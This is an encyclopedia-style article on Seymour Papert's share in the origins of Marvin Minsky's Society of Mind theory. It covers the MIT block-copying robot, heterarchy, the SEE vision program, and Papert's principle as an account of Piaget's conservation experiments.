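# Seymour Papert's part in the origins of the Society of Mind theory

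## What the Society of Mind theory says, and who Minsky and Papert were

The Society of Mind theory holds that a mind consists of a very large number of simple processes, none of them intelligent alone, and that intelligence arises from the way they interact. Marvin Minsky (1927–2016), an American mathematician and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, published it in 1986 in a book of the same name, and most readers know it as his. But Minsky shared the credit with Seymour Papert (1928–2016), a South African-born mathematician better known to the public for his work on children and computers, and traced the theory to their years of joint work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Papert's share is hard to determine because only Minsky's name is on the cover and the two men worked so closely that few documents separate their contributions.

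### Agents and agencies

In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky (1986) began by requiring that an explanation of the mind end in parts that have no thoughts or feelings of their own. If an explanation relies on a smaller thinker inside the head, that thinker still has to be explained. He compared such explanations to a nineteenth-century chess-playing "machine" that worked because a man was hiding inside it. His rule was to check every part for intelligence and replace any part that had to do something complicated with a group of parts that do simpler things.

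In this theory, an agent is any mental process simple enough to understand by itself. It is not a person and has little in common with the AI programs that people now call agents. An agency is a group of agents that together do something none of them could do alone. In *Examining the Society of Mind*, a review of the theory for people who might want to program it, Singh (2003) put an agent at about the scale of a subroutine or a data structure.

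Minsky's main example is a child stacking blocks. In this example, the child's mind has an agent called Builder, which makes towers. Builder activates three others: Begin chooses a place for the tower, Add puts on another block, and End checks whether the tower is high enough. Add is still too complicated, so it is divided into Find, Get and Put. Get uses Move to bring the hand to the block and Grasp to close the fingers on it, while Put uses Move again and then Release. Find depends on See, which has to pick out blocks of any colour or size, in any light, even when other objects partly hide them. These agents are divided further until no remaining part needs intelligence.

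No single agent in this scheme can build a tower. Builder is only a few switches that turn other agents on and off. A complete list of the agents would not explain the skill, because the same agents wired differently would do something else, or nothing. Find and Grasp might each work perfectly and still bring the tower down if Find picked a block that was already holding up the top. Some connection between the search for a block and the child's goal prevents this. Minsky made the general point with a box that holds a mouse. The mouse can walk around any single board, but six boards nailed together confine it because each blocks a different direction.

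"Agent" and "agency" can therefore describe the same thing. To a driver, a steering wheel is an agency that changes the car's direction. To a mechanic, it is one agent in a larger agency, turning a shaft that turns a gear. In the same way, Builder appears from outside to know how to build, although there is no knowledge inside it.

The theory also covers conflict between agents. Minsky added an agent called Wrecker, which knocks towers down, and put it and Builder under a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks. When the child stops building and smashes the tower, control has passed from Builder to Wrecker. The theory explains this change without a central self that weighs the options and chooses.

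The word "society" can mislead, because human members of a society are general-purpose. A baker can learn to drive a bus, and can follow most of what a bus driver tells her. Singh warned that agents are nothing like this, because each is narrowly specialised. Grasp, for example, only closes a hand. By his account, Minsky and Papert also thought most agents too simple to understand one another's signals, and most messages too complicated to pass around, so agents often have to affect one another indirectly. Some of Minsky's own phrasing can mislead too. He described the child's mind as containing "a host of smaller minds" and had Builder asking other agents for help. Read literally, this would explain a mind by filling it with smaller minds that also need explaining.

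The word does capture variety. Allen Newell, another founder of AI research, had written in 1962 that a problem-solving program should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net", and Singh took this as the conventional view of the time. Minsky and Papert came to think that no single method of that kind would be enough, even for ordinary tasks such as seeing and grasping.

### Two mathematicians

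Minsky had worked on machines made of many simple parts before he knew Papert. He studied mathematics and psychology at Harvard, and in 1951, as a graduate student at Princeton, he built a learning machine called Snarc with a fellow student, Dean Edmonds. It used about three hundred vacuum tubes to imitate a small network of nerve cells. A simulated rat wandered through a maze in the circuits, and each correct choice made the same choice more likely the next time. In 1986 Minsky described his plan for it as "a multi-agent learning machine", though he may have been applying his later vocabulary to his earlier work. He also recalled that Snarc's limitations had convinced him that a more versatile machine would have to exploit many other principles. If he remembered correctly, he already distrusted single mechanisms, one ingredient of the theory, about a decade before Papert reached MIT.

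Papert came to the subject through mathematics and philosophy. He took a doctorate in mathematics in Johannesburg in 1952 and a second at Cambridge in 1959, and did research at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. According to Schultz's *Omni* magazine interview, *Seymour Papert*, Papert first met the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget in 1958. Piaget studied how children come to understand concepts such as number, order and space. He treated their development as evidence about what knowledge is and how it grows, and held that much of this development happens without teaching.

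Papert told Schultz that a month before meeting Piaget, he had quarrelled with a friend over how bad Piaget's work was. At the time, he knew Piaget as a theorist of what children cannot yet do. When they first met, they discussed a dispute between Bertrand Russell and Henri Poincaré over the foundations of mathematics, and Piaget brought children into it. Papert came away seeing the child as a kind of philosopher. He also described Piaget's account of number in terms similar to the Society of Mind, saying that simple structures such as ordering and nearness develop separately and number emerges only when they come together. But he gave this description after decades of work with Minsky, so it is weak evidence of how he read Piaget in 1958.

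Papert (1988) wrote in *One AI or Many?* that he and Minsky met at a conference where their papers had "an unlikely degree of overlap" about what certain learning networks could do. Minsky told the same story in *My work with Seymour Papert on neural networks*, recorded in January 2011, and said they met in England. Neither gave a year, but Schultz dates the meeting to Papert's stay in England in the late 1950s and early 1960s.

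Minsky wrote that Papert came to MIT in 1963 after five years with Piaget in Geneva. MIT News also gives 1963, but Schultz writes that visa trouble, caused by Papert's activity against apartheid, delayed him "until the mid-Sixties". The year 1963 is better supported. The five years would have begun in 1958, but they overlap with Papert's Cambridge doctorate and his time in England, so he probably did not spend them continuously in Geneva.

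Sources also describe the laboratory's founding differently. MIT News calls Papert a cofounder, with Minsky, of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. According to Minsky, he and the computer scientist John McCarthy started an Artificial Intelligence Project in 1959, and McCarthy left for Stanford in 1963, the year Papert arrived. Both accounts can be true, because the project only became a separate laboratory around the end of the 1960s. Minsky wrote that he and Papert ran the place jointly for a decade, each free to leave decisions to the other.

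Minsky and Papert's first book together was *Perceptrons* (1969), a mathematical study of what one simple class of learning network can and cannot do. Papert later wrote that he and Minsky had stopped asking whether such networks were good and begun asking which tasks they suited.

### From the meeting to the book

- **Late 1950s or early 1960s:** Minsky and Papert meet in England.
- **1963:** Papert joins Minsky at MIT.
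- **Late 1960s:** With their students they build a robot that stacks children's blocks.
- **1969:** They publish *Perceptrons*.
- **1970:** Papert and colleagues found a group to develop Logo, a programming language for children.
- **Early 1970s:** The two men begin to formulate the Society of Mind.
- **1973:** Their former student Patrick Winston takes over as director of the laboratory.
- **1974:** Minsky alone publishes "A Framework for Representing Knowledge", a paper on how a mind might package what it knows about familiar situations.
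- **Middle 1970s:** They work on a joint draft of a book about societies of mind, and abandon it.
- **1980:** Papert publishes *Mindstorms*, on children and computers. Minsky publishes a theory of memory that becomes part of the Society of Mind.
- **1986:** Minsky publishes *The Society of Mind*. Its copyright page carries both 1985 and 1986, which may be why the National Space Society's *Marvin Minsky*, a short biography, dates it to 1985.

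Sources give different dates for the start of the theory. Singh and the National Space Society both give the early 1970s. Minsky traced many of the ideas back to the robot of the late 1960s, but he also wrote that the parts of the puzzle "began to fit together in my mind in the mid-1970s". These statements need not conflict, since they may refer to the experience that prompted the theory, the first attempts to state it, and the form it took in the book. The date still affects how much credit Papert receives, because he was present throughout if the theory began in the 1960s, but had a much smaller part if it began when the pieces came together in Minsky's mind in the mid-1970s.

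Papert could have had a large share in the general claim that minds are societies and little or none in the particular mechanisms. By Minsky's account, several of the mechanisms came late. One is the K-line, an agent that partly restores an earlier state of mind by switching a set of other agents back on. Minsky published the K-line theory in 1980.

### Three kinds of evidence

The laboratory's record depends least on memory, because it consists of reports, programs and machines from the years in question. But its authorship is joint, so it doesn't show who had an idea first. The laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, for example, describes its theories of intelligence as "closely bound to the study of development of intelligence in children", and expresses the hope that its education project will grow into a centre like Piaget's in Geneva. Papert had worked at Piaget's centre,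 which may suggest that these ideas were his, but the report refers to "our" theories throughout the passage. The two men's training doesn't settle the question either, because Minsky wrote that before they met they had already worked in the same areas of mathematics, with similar concerns about machinery and similar attitudes to psychology.

The clearest difference between Minsky and Papert in 1963 was that Papert had worked with Piaget in Geneva, so research on children's thinking is the natural place to look for something he brought with him. Minsky even named one of the book's principles of mental growth after Papert. But a similarity between Piaget's ideas and the Society of Mind does not prove that Minsky got them from Papert, since Minsky could read Piaget for himself and had been interested in psychology since his student days.

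The remaining evidence, which consists of drafts, credits and recollections, is the only direct evidence of who did what. Minsky wrote that he had deleted every reference to scientific evidence from the published book because so many of its statements were speculations, so its citations are little help. He also wrote that he could thank only a few of the people who had influenced its central concept. Later accounts by the National Space Society and Communications of the ACM, the magazine of the main American computing society, name both men but do not divide the work between them. Singh's fuller history quotes the joint draft and several of Minsky's papers as well as the book, but it too attributes the early ideas about societies of agents to both men.

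The recollections were also made long after the events. In 2011, about half a century after the meeting in England, Minsky said that he had worked with Papert "continuously for the next 30 years". In 1986 he had described a decade of running the laboratory together, after which each turned to different goals. The 1986 account fits the chronology better. When Schultz asked Papert about "your 'society theory of mind'", Papert replied that he and Minsky had worked on it together, and described the idea without saying which parts were his.

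## Evidence from the laboratory: the block-building robot and the joint reports

In the 1960s Minsky, Papert and their students connected a camera and a mechanical arm to a computer and tried to make the machine copy structures of children's blocks. It had to work out which blocks were in a structure and how they supported one another, then build a duplicate. Minsky later said that the Society of Mind theory owed more to this project than to psychology. He and Papert also described the work in reports and funding proposals that both men signed, so readers can compare his later account with what they wrote at the time.

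### Why no single method worked

Minsky and Papert dated the robot's first tower-building programs to 1965–66 in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973* (1973). (ARPA, a research agency of the US Defense Department, paid for most of the laboratory's work.) Those programs could see only well-lit blocks that did not hide one another. Copying a whole structure took longer. In a report for 1967–68, reprinted with their *1968–1969 Progress Report* (1969), they expected to demonstrate it in 1969. In October 1971, they wrote in *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1971–1972* (1971) that "last year" the machine had examined a group of blocks that partly hid one another, taken it apart and rebuilt it in mirror image.

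Most earlier vision programs followed a fixed sequence of cleaning up the picture, looking for edges, grouping the edges into objects and identifying the objects. Minsky and Papert argued in 1969 that this fails because each stage passes its mistakes to the next. Their student Arnold Griffith had measured the brightness along lines across a picture of three dull white cubes on a dark background. The cubes' outer edges produced sharp steps in brightness, but an edge between two faces of the same cube often produced only a weak signal, such as a thin highlight that a coarse scan could miss. A program sensitive enough to find these faint edges would also find false ones, because shadows, a reflection of one cube in another and a spot of dirt changed the brightness too.

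Other researchers started from surfaces. In *Smart Machines*, Minsky (1996) recalled that attempts to find each surface by its texture and shading sometimes worked but were never dependable. His recollection matches the laboratory's own texts from the time, such as *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, in which Minsky and Papert (1970) admitted that "we still scarcely understand textures at all".

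The area immediately around a line often did not show whether it was an edge or a shadow, so the program also needed information about which objects were likely to be there. Griffith built a system that used such information. It found some of the edges, treated them as edges of blocks, and worked out where the missing lines ought to be, for example where one would complete a face. It then tested only those places, which left tens of possible lines to check instead of thousands.

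Methods could also make up for each other's weaknesses. One program found an object's distance by adjusting the camera's focus, and another by reasoning about which objects seemed to be supporting which. The focus method was less accurate, but it didn't make the large errors that the other occasionally made. According to the October 1971 proposal, the two together were reliable and precise.

Singh quotes Minsky's 1986 conclusion that this experience, "more than anything we'd learned about psychology", led him and Papert to many of their ideas about societies of mind. The reports support the link between the experience and the ideas, since they describe the same failures and the same remedy more than a decade before the book. They give less support to the comparison with psychology. In an October 1971 funding proposal, Minsky and Papert wrote that they owed "much of what we believe are important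 new conceptions" about organising knowledge in programs to their work on educating children. They had a motive to make the laboratory's projects look connected, but they wrote the proposal much closer to the events than Minsky wrote his book.

### SEE

Adolfo Guzman, one of the laboratory's students, wrote a program called SEE for his doctoral dissertation of 1968. It started from a finished line drawing, in which lines divide the picture into regions. A cube seen from one corner, for example, has three regions, one for each visible face. SEE decided which regions belonged to the same object, without any stored description of a cube or a pyramid. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a lightly corrected edition of the laboratory's *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, explained how it used the corners in the drawing:

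- At a fork, three lines meet and every angle between them is less than 180 degrees. Three faces of one object usually meet there, so SEE links each pair of regions.
- At an arrow, three lines meet and one of the angles is more than 180 degrees. SEE links the two regions inside the smaller angles, which are usually two faces of one object.
- At a tee, one line stops against the side of another. This usually means that an object's edge has passed behind something else, so SEE adds no link and may cancel one suggested by a nearby corner.

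In a drawing of a single cube, the middle corner is a fork, which links all three faces. Each line leaving that corner ends at an arrow on the cube's outline, which links the two faces beside the line a second time. Every pair of faces then has two links, so SEE groups the three faces as one object. If another cube stands in front, the outline of the cube behind it ends in tees, and the rules don't link the two cubes there. When cubes touch, a corner can produce a false link between them. SEE therefore first groups faces that share two or more links, then breaks any single link between groups. It correctly divided a drawing of four blocks, with thirteen regions and thirty corners, into four objects.

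The rules fail when a corner has an unusual cause. A fork in a hollow corner, for example, can link faces of different objects. In some simple figures, SEE also joined all the regions into one body where a person would see several. It had trouble with walls and other repetitive patterns of blocks, and it could not use knowledge of common shapes to correct itself. Minsky and Papert thought it was a virtue that SEE got so far without such knowledge, but "a fault to insist on this".

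Minsky and Papert also criticised SEE for offering only one answer. If SEE reported an object that a second program could not match to any known shape, they wanted the second program to be able to send back a "complaint" and SEE to respond with a different grouping. Another student, Martin Rattner, wrote SEEMORE, a program that could do part of this. When a drawing allowed several plausible divisions, it chose one and stored the others. In one example it first reported three bodies, and after a complaint would propose dividing one of them in two.

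The 1970 proposal contains a similar plan for the repetitive walls. Minsky and Papert wanted to make SEE report that it was failing because the scene was repetitive, rather than make it better at such scenes. A controlling program could then use this "excuse" to call a different method. Their student Patrick Winston already had a program that recognised many repetitive patterns. The plan resembles the later theory in that it makes a weak program useful by combining it with others. But these programs exchanged quite detailed messages, whereas most agents in the Society of Mind are too simple to understand one another.

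### Heterarchy

Minsky and Papert came to call this kind of organisation a heterarchy, in which programs can call on and correct one another instead of passing commands down a single chain. In the 1969 report they still called it a "vertical" system, as opposed to the "horizontal" sequence of stages, and wrote that they lacked the experience to discuss it in the abstract. In the 1970 proposal they replaced "vertical" with "heterarchical", a term they credited to the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch.

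That proposal describes a vision system made of small modules. Each module could question the data it received, suggest work for other modules and explain its own failures. For example, the program that matched objects to known shapes could suggest dividing an object that looked like two bodies. But Minsky and Papert did not let the modules communicate freely, because they did not yet know how to allocate computing resources or decide which module was responsible for which data. An "executive module" was to give the orders and choose which suggestions to follow, so their first design for a heterarchy still had a central controller.

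In October 1971 Minsky and Papert explained heterarchy by comparing programs to human specialists in a large organisation. In the older arrangement, each specialist works on one part of a problem, passes on the result and is finished. In a heterarchy, the specialists can consult one another and send the problem back. Minsky and Papert warned that this could become chaotic without shared conventions, and said that setting up those conventions was one of their central technical problems. They also admitted that the new vision system made little use of its ability to work this way. Its success in copying the blocks is therefore weak evidence for heterarchy.

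The progress report of December 1971 applied the idea to minds. Minsky and Papert observed that two computer procedures often use each other, so neither is simply a part of the other, and presumed that the same happens in thought. They also wrote that programming had forced scientists to understand how intelligent behaviour could "emerge from simple interactions". By June 1973 they described an intelligence as a system with "a large number of interacting but separate parts" and rejected the search for one powerful principle behind it. They guessed that it had fewer subsystems than an Apollo space mission. These two texts contain most of the Society of Mind's general claim, though not the name.

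Allen Newell described problem solving very differently in 1962. Singh quotes him comparing the problem solver to an explorer who has "a single context" and takes it with him everywhere. In Newell's scheme one process keeps track of the whole problem, while in a heterarchy different programs can hold different kinds of knowledge and reach conflicting conclusions about what is in front of them. The executive module of 1970 falls somewhere between the two. Minsky and Papert were also closer to Newell's tradition than this contrast suggests. They acknowledged in 1970 that many of their ideas came from colleagues elsewhere, especially at Stanford and at Carnegie, where Newell worked.

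### "Agent" and "society"

These texts' accounts of vision and heterarchy do not use "agent" or "society" in their later senses. Where "agent" appears, it means a complete intelligent system. The 1971 progress report, for example, describes an "intelligent agent" that can plan, test and correct its own procedures, almost the opposite of an agent in the Society of Mind. Minsky and Papert called the parts of a system "modules" in 1970 and often "specialists" in 1973. They also wrote of "demons", dormant programs that become active when a particular event occurs, and credited that name to the computer scientist Oliver Selfridge.

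The comparison with specialists in an organisation is the closest they came to "society". It still differs considerably from the later theory, because human specialists are intelligent on their own. The vocabulary of the Society of Mind therefore probably came after much of the thinking behind it. By 1976, when the joint draft was substantial, "agents" meant the parts of a mind.

### Papert, Minsky and their students

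Papert's own part is easiest to see at the beginning. *The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966), a memo that lists only him as author, sets out a plan for the laboratory's summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. It divides the work into ten parts and assigns most of them to named people, with Gerald Sussman coordinating the meetings. In July the system was to analyse balls, bricks and cylinders that did not overlap, against a plain background. In August the group would move on to objects such as cigarette packs with writing on them, and then to tools and cups. The plan was very optimistic, and seven years later Minsky and Papert wrote that the laboratory's vision system could still handle only flat-sided objects with uniform surfaces.

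The memo shows that Papert was planning the vision work by the summer of 1966. It is weaker evidence that he already had the idea of a society of processes. Dividing a program into ten groups of tasks is ordinary engineering, and his plan began with surfaces instead of lines, the approach that Minsky later remembered as undependable. But Papert recognised that some tasks depended on one another. He wrote that separating objects from their background was "really inseparable in practice" from describing their shapes and surfaces. He also planned for one program to keep calling another until it had a satisfactory set of regions.

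Leslie Lamport, who later became a leading computer scientist, was responsible for that program. He documented his work that October in the 25-page *Summer Vision Programs* (Lamport, 1966). In a later note, he wrote that he did not remember the document, although it seemed to describe the programs he had written. His lapse is a reason to be cautious about everyone's recollections of these years.

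After 1966 the laboratory's record rarely separates Papert's work from Minsky's. The 1967–68 report names the people responsible for each project but puts both men's names on the sections about the robot and the mathematics of vision. The October 1971 proposal adds "and staff" to their signatures. None of these texts establishes which of the two first saw that the robot needed many methods, who proposed the word "heterarchy", or who wrote the passages that apply it to minds.

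The idea could also have come partly from a student. Guzman, Griffith and Rattner wrote programs whose failures showed the laboratory what was missing. Carl Hewitt designed PLANNER, the programming language that Minsky and Papert chose for connecting the vision modules. Terry Winograd used a version of it in a program that answered questions and obeyed commands in ordinary English about blocks. Minsky and Papert called his program the first major example of the new style. Winston, Berthold Horn and Eugene Freuder built the vision system that copied the blocks. In 1973 or 1974, Scott Fahlman wrote an essay about packets of knowledge that become active together. Minsky later called it "one of the clearest images of how societies of mind might work".

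The 1973 proposal lists the people working on more than twenty projects in language, vision and robotics. Minsky appears once and Papert does not appear. His absence does not necessarily mean that he had little to do with the laboratory's AI research by then, because the proposal was addressed to ARPA, and the National Science Foundation paid for the laboratory's research on children and education. One of the listed projects depended on that research. Ira Goldstein was writing a program to find mistakes in programs written by beginners in Logo, which came from Papert's group.

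## Evidence from children: Piaget's experiments and Papert's principle

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky credits Papert by name with one explanation, which concerns conservation, Piaget's term for knowing that an amount stays the same when only its appearance changes. Children usually get this wrong at about five and right at about seven. Papert proposed that the older children have found a better way to manage abilities the younger ones already have. Different versions of this idea appear in Minsky and Papert's joint report of December 1971, a 1980 publication by Papert, and Minsky's book.

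### Eggs, egg cups and water jars

In one of Piaget's experiments, a child looks at a row of eggs and a matching row of egg cups and agrees that there are as many eggs as egg cups. The experimenter spreads the eggs out and asks whether there are now more eggs or more egg cups. According to Minsky and Papert, a typical five-year-old answers "More eggs" and a typical seven-year-old answers "Of course not!"

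In *Piaget's Experiments*, section 10.1 of his book, Minsky argued that the older children's better counting cannot explain the results of a second experiment, in which there is nothing to count. The child agrees that two short, wide jars hold equal amounts of water. The experimenter then pours the water from one of them into a tall, thin jar. Younger children usually say that the tall jar has more, while older children say that it is the same water and so the same amount.

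The usual explanation was that appearances mislead younger children, and that older children have developed the reasoning needed to overrule them. Minsky and Papert objected that a younger child can reliably tell which of two things is taller and which is wider. The child therefore sees both dimensions, but chooses height when the question is about "more". They thought this choice was sensible because comparing heights works often enough to be worth keeping as a rule, even if it sometimes fails. Children find out who is bigger by standing back to back, and share a bottle of cola between identical glasses by matching the levels.

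They also argued that younger children have the necessary logic, since magic surprises them. This argument is weak. In section 10.6, *About Piaget's Experiments*, Minsky himself wrote that disappearing tricks do not entertain the youngest children, presumably because so much already seems inexplicable to them.

Experiments in which the child cannot see the water provide better evidence. If the experimenter pours it behind a screen and describes what is happening, younger children may say that the amounts are the same, then change their minds when they see the jars. Minsky wrote in section 10.2, *Reasoning about Amounts*, that "quite a few" younger children answer correctly in this version. *Quotes*, a web page of quotations, describes second-hand a similar experiment by the psychologist Jerome Bruner. Several times in a row, children said that the tall glass had more when they could see it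 and denied it when the glasses were hidden.

If these descriptions are accurate, the younger children can give the right answer as well as the wrong one, which is hard to explain if they lack the idea that the amount stays the same. But children who answer correctly when a screen blocks their view may not understand why the answer is correct. They may only be repeating that the amounts were equal before, since they can see nothing that suggests a change. Neither Minsky's book nor the joint report gives the number of children who changed their answers.

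The mistake isn't only about vocabulary, though young children may take "more" to mean "taller" or "longer". In response to that explanation, Minsky said that most of them still reach for the taller, thinner jar of orange juice when the experimenter offers the choice without words. A lecturer in a psychology course published by MIT OpenCourseWare describes the same result with sweets. The child asks for the longer arrangement and explains that it has more.

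In another of Piaget's tasks, however, children do seem to change the question. Minsky and Papert described a child who had counted three horses and two cows and was then asked whether there were more horses or more animals. The child answered that there were more horses, "three horses and two animals". When later asked to repeat the question, the child said it was whether there were more horses or more cows. Minsky and Papert thought the child had learned never to count anything twice, a good method that did not suit this question, and had therefore turned it into one about two separate groups.

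### The supervising process of 1971

Minsky and Papert concluded that younger children have several ways of describing an amount but don't know which to use. In particular, these children have not learned to sort their descriptions into kinds, such as "spatial" and "numerical". A teacher's explanation that the eggs take up more space but are the same in number depends on this distinction, which the child has yet to make.

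The joint report contains an imagined sequence for a child who can make such distinctions. A supervising process chooses among the rules for comparing the eggs and the egg cups:

1. It starts with spatial rules and tries extent. The eggs reach further than before, so there are more.
2. It checks this against another spatial rule, sparseness. The eggs are further apart, so there are fewer. The two answers conflict, and it rejects the spatial rules.
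3. It tries counting, but there are too many eggs to count.
4. It turns to the history of the eggs. Nobody has added or removed any, so the number is the same. Spreading them out is also reversible, which again means that the number is the same. These answers agree, so it accepts them.

A similar sequence would work for the water, though without counting. Minsky and Papert did not say how long each step takes. Some of the sequence might happen while a child solves one problem, and some over years of development. They rejected two simpler theories, that children learn each kind of conservation separately and that one principle explains them all. They thought conservation resulted from "an improvement in the child's procedures" for dealing with many descriptions.

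This is already close to the principle Minsky later named after Papert. Its weakness is the supervising process, which has to classify rules, recognise contradictions and decide what to try next. That one process contains much of the intelligence the theory is supposed to explain. By Minsky's later standard, the theory would have to divide it into simpler parts.

### Tall, Thin and Confined

In section 10.3 of *The Society of Mind* (1986), titled "Priorities", Minsky explained the water-jar experiment with three agents. Tall answers "more" for whatever is taller. Thin answers "less" for whatever is thinner. Confined answers "same" if nothing has been added or removed. When the water is in the tall jar, all three are active and their answers conflict.

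Minsky suggested that younger children settle such conflicts with a fixed order of priority in which Tall comes first. This usually works because taller things are often larger in other ways. Putting Confined first would give the right answer here, but no fixed order would be right every time.

The older child has two new agents, Appearance and History, that manage the others without needing any knowledge of water. In *Papert's Principle*, a section from a later edition of the book, Minsky (1988) explained that Appearance manages Tall and Thin. It passes on "more" if only Tall is active and "less" if only Thin is active. If both are active, it passes on nothing, and History then determines the result, using the output of Confined.

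The result depends on which agents share a manager. Minsky wrote that grouping Tall with Confined would make things worse, but he did not work through the case. By the same rule, Tall and Confined would cancel each other out and leave the decision to Thin.

| How the child's agents are organised | What happens when the water is in the tall jar | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order, with Tall first | Tall decides | More |
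| Tall and Thin share a manager | They cancel out, and Confined decides | Same |
| Tall and Confined share a manager | They cancel out, and Thin decides | Less |

All three rows use the same three agents, so only the way the agents are organised separates the right answer from the two wrong ones. Minsky generalised this as Papert's principle, which holds that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth depend on "acquiring new administrative ways to use what one already knows", as well as on acquiring new skills.

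In section 10.5, *The Society-of-More*, Minsky applied the same idea to the eggs. The Society-of-More is his name for the whole agency a child uses to compare amounts. Its spatial part considers how far the eggs extend and how thinly they are spread, and withdraws when these conflict. If the child can count, a numerical part then decides. Otherwise the decision passes to History, which uses Confined and another agent, Reversible.

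This is almost the same order as in 1971, which was extent, sparseness, number and then history. The kinds of evidence hardly changed in fifteen years, but the way of choosing among them did. In the 1971 version, a supervisor examines the rules and rejects those that fail, while in the 1986 version, conflicting rules cancel one another out and whatever remains determines the decision.

The newer version still needs an order of priority that puts number before history. In reply to an imagined critic, Minsky admitted that a conflict between Appearance and History would paralyse the system unless it had further levels. He added that adults can fall back on other explanations, such as evaporation or theft.

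### Papert's own account

*Mindstorms* (Papert, 1980) presented a version with simple agents that silence one another six years before Minsky's book. Papert too began with three agents. The first judges every amount by its height and the second by its width. The third, which he called the history agent, answers that two amounts are the same because they were the same before. In the younger child, the height agent has the most influence.

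Papert considered three ways in which this could change. The height agent could become more sophisticated and judge only between containers of equal width. The history agent could become the most influential. Or the height and width agents could neutralise each other by giving contradictory answers. He preferred the last possibility because it was the simplest, but it raised the question of why all three agents, which disagree, don't cancel out and leave the child with no opinion.

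His answer was a fourth agent, called "geom" (apparently short for geometry), that supervises only height and width. If those two agents agree, geom passes on their answer with great authority. If they disagree, geom and both agents lose their influence, and the history agent decides. Geom registers only whether the two agents agree and, if so, on what. It does not understand why they give their answers.

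Minsky's managers work in nearly the same way. The main difference is the agent concerned with the past. Papert's history agent is so simple that it would answer "same" even if someone had added water. Minsky's Confined has to detect whether anyone has added or removed anything, a harder task that would itself need explaining. In this respect Papert's version follows the theory's rule about simple parts more strictly. He still called it "absurdly oversimplified" and thought a real explanation would need dozens or hundreds of agents.

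In a footnote, Papert presented the explanation as a simplified example from a theory "being developed by Marvin Minsky and the author", which they would discuss in "our forthcoming book", so in 1980 he still expected the book to be by both of them. In his acknowledgments he called Minsky the most important person in his intellectual life while the ideas in *Mindstorms* were developing. He also wrote that his background in mathematics and Piagetian psychology had naturally drawn him to models of how children come to deal with size and quantity, which makes conservation a likely subject for him to have brought to the collaboration.

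Minsky was more definite, writing that Papert first proposed this explanation of the difference between younger and older children in the 1960s, when the two men were beginning to explore the Society of Mind. Singh dates the start of that work to the early 1970s. Minsky had nothing to gain by crediting someone else for part of his own book, so his attribution is fairly strong evidence, although he made it about twenty years later.

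It is less clear how much of the explanation dates from the 1960s. Papert probably first proposed the general idea that children need better ways to manage what they know. The mechanism of simple managers that fall silent when their agents disagree probably came later, since he and Minsky described a much more capable supervisor in 1971. Papert published the simpler mechanism in a book before Minsky did, but the footnote about joint work leaves open who devised it.

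### Where the managers come from

Papert's principle describes what changes when a child learns conservation, but it is less successful at explaining how the change happens. A child could group agents in many useless ways, and Minsky asked in section 10.7, *The Concept of Concept*, what prevents a child from inventing a category such as green, tall and recently touched. No child has time to test every combination. Minsky answered that the mind tries to combine related agents first. For example, the agents Tall and Thin both compare spatial qualities, and he thought they probably lie close together in the brain and share many parts.

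This guess is plausible, but it leaves the hardest part unexplained. An adult who already knows about spatial qualities can easily see that Tall and Thin are related, but a child's mind has to detect the relationship without that knowledge. Minsky's only suggestion for how it does this was the speculation about the brain.

In section 10.9, *Learning a Hierarchy*, Minsky suggested how a new manager could take over safely. The mind could build it as a detour around the old system and give it control only when it could do everything important that the old system did. The child could then keep comparing things while learning a better method. This suggestion does not explain why the mind builds that particular detour, or why most children finish it at about the same age. Minsky imagined a biologist asking whether genes might be the reason children end up with such similar abilities. He called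 the question profound and left its discussion to an appendix.

Papert also had little evidence about where the supervisor comes from. He thought it had to grow out of something the child already knew, so he rejected adding an agent that calculates volume from height and cross-section. He suggested that the child might model the supervisor on a father who does not quite keep order in the family. He even speculated about a connection with Freud's Oedipal crisis, but admitted he had no evidence for it.

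Attempts to teach conservation provide some indirect support for the principle. Minsky wrote in section 10.8, *Education and Development*, that children can learn the right answers through explanation and practice but seldom apply them outside the lesson. He guessed that a child without the managers has to learn each case as a separate rule with its own exceptions. This fits the principle, but children might fail to apply what they were taught for other reasons, and Minsky gave no figures.

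Minsky also told a story about his five-year-old daughter Julie. Gilbert Voyat, a student of both Papert and Piaget, tried the water-jar experiment on her. She said that one jar looked as if it had more, but that Voyat should ask her twin brother: "He has conservation already." Minsky took this as a sign that a child can have many of the necessary abilities before they are properly organised. Julie may also have picked up the word "conservation" from the adults around her.

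Robert Lawler, a member of Papert's Logo group, made a much more thorough study for his doctorate at MIT, which he completed in 1979. He set out to observe everything his six-year-old daughter Miriam did for six months, during which she learned to add. According to Papert, Lawler found that she connected several small areas of knowledge, each traceable to particular earlier experiences, rather than acquiring a single uniform procedure for addition.

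Lawler's study supports the claim that children can make progress by connecting what they already know in a new way. But Lawler studied only his own daughter, and he worked in the group whose ideas the study supported. The study also concerned addition, so it does not show that children learn conservation by acquiring managers like Papert's.

Papert's principle is difficult to test because its supporters can accommodate almost any result. Minsky considered evidence that very young children have concepts of quantity and that many can count the eggs. He replied that this made explanations like Papert's more necessary, because these children had the right methods but did not use them. This reply is reasonable, but if failure means that the managers are missing and success on an easier task means that the other agents are present, neither result can count against the theory. A stronger test would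 need evidence of the managers other than the answers they are supposed to explain.

### What Papert took from Piaget

In *Mindstorms*, Papert wrote that he moved from Geneva to MIT in 1964, a year later than the date Minsky and MIT News gave. He added that without Piaget he would have become "a real mathematician".

Papert's explanation of conservation borrows directly from Piaget. Piaget described mental operations as forming organised systems, which he called *groupements*, and Papert used one of their principles for his idea that height and width cancel each other out. Papert wrote that readers who knew Piaget's technical work might find the two models much alike, and that "in a fundamental sense they would be right".

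Papert differed from Piaget about the size of the mind's parts. In *The Conservation of Piaget* (1988), he wrote that Piaget explained thought through large, encompassing structures, whereas the Society of Mind allows active parts of every size. An agent that judges only height, for example, is far smaller than anything Piaget would have treated as a structure.

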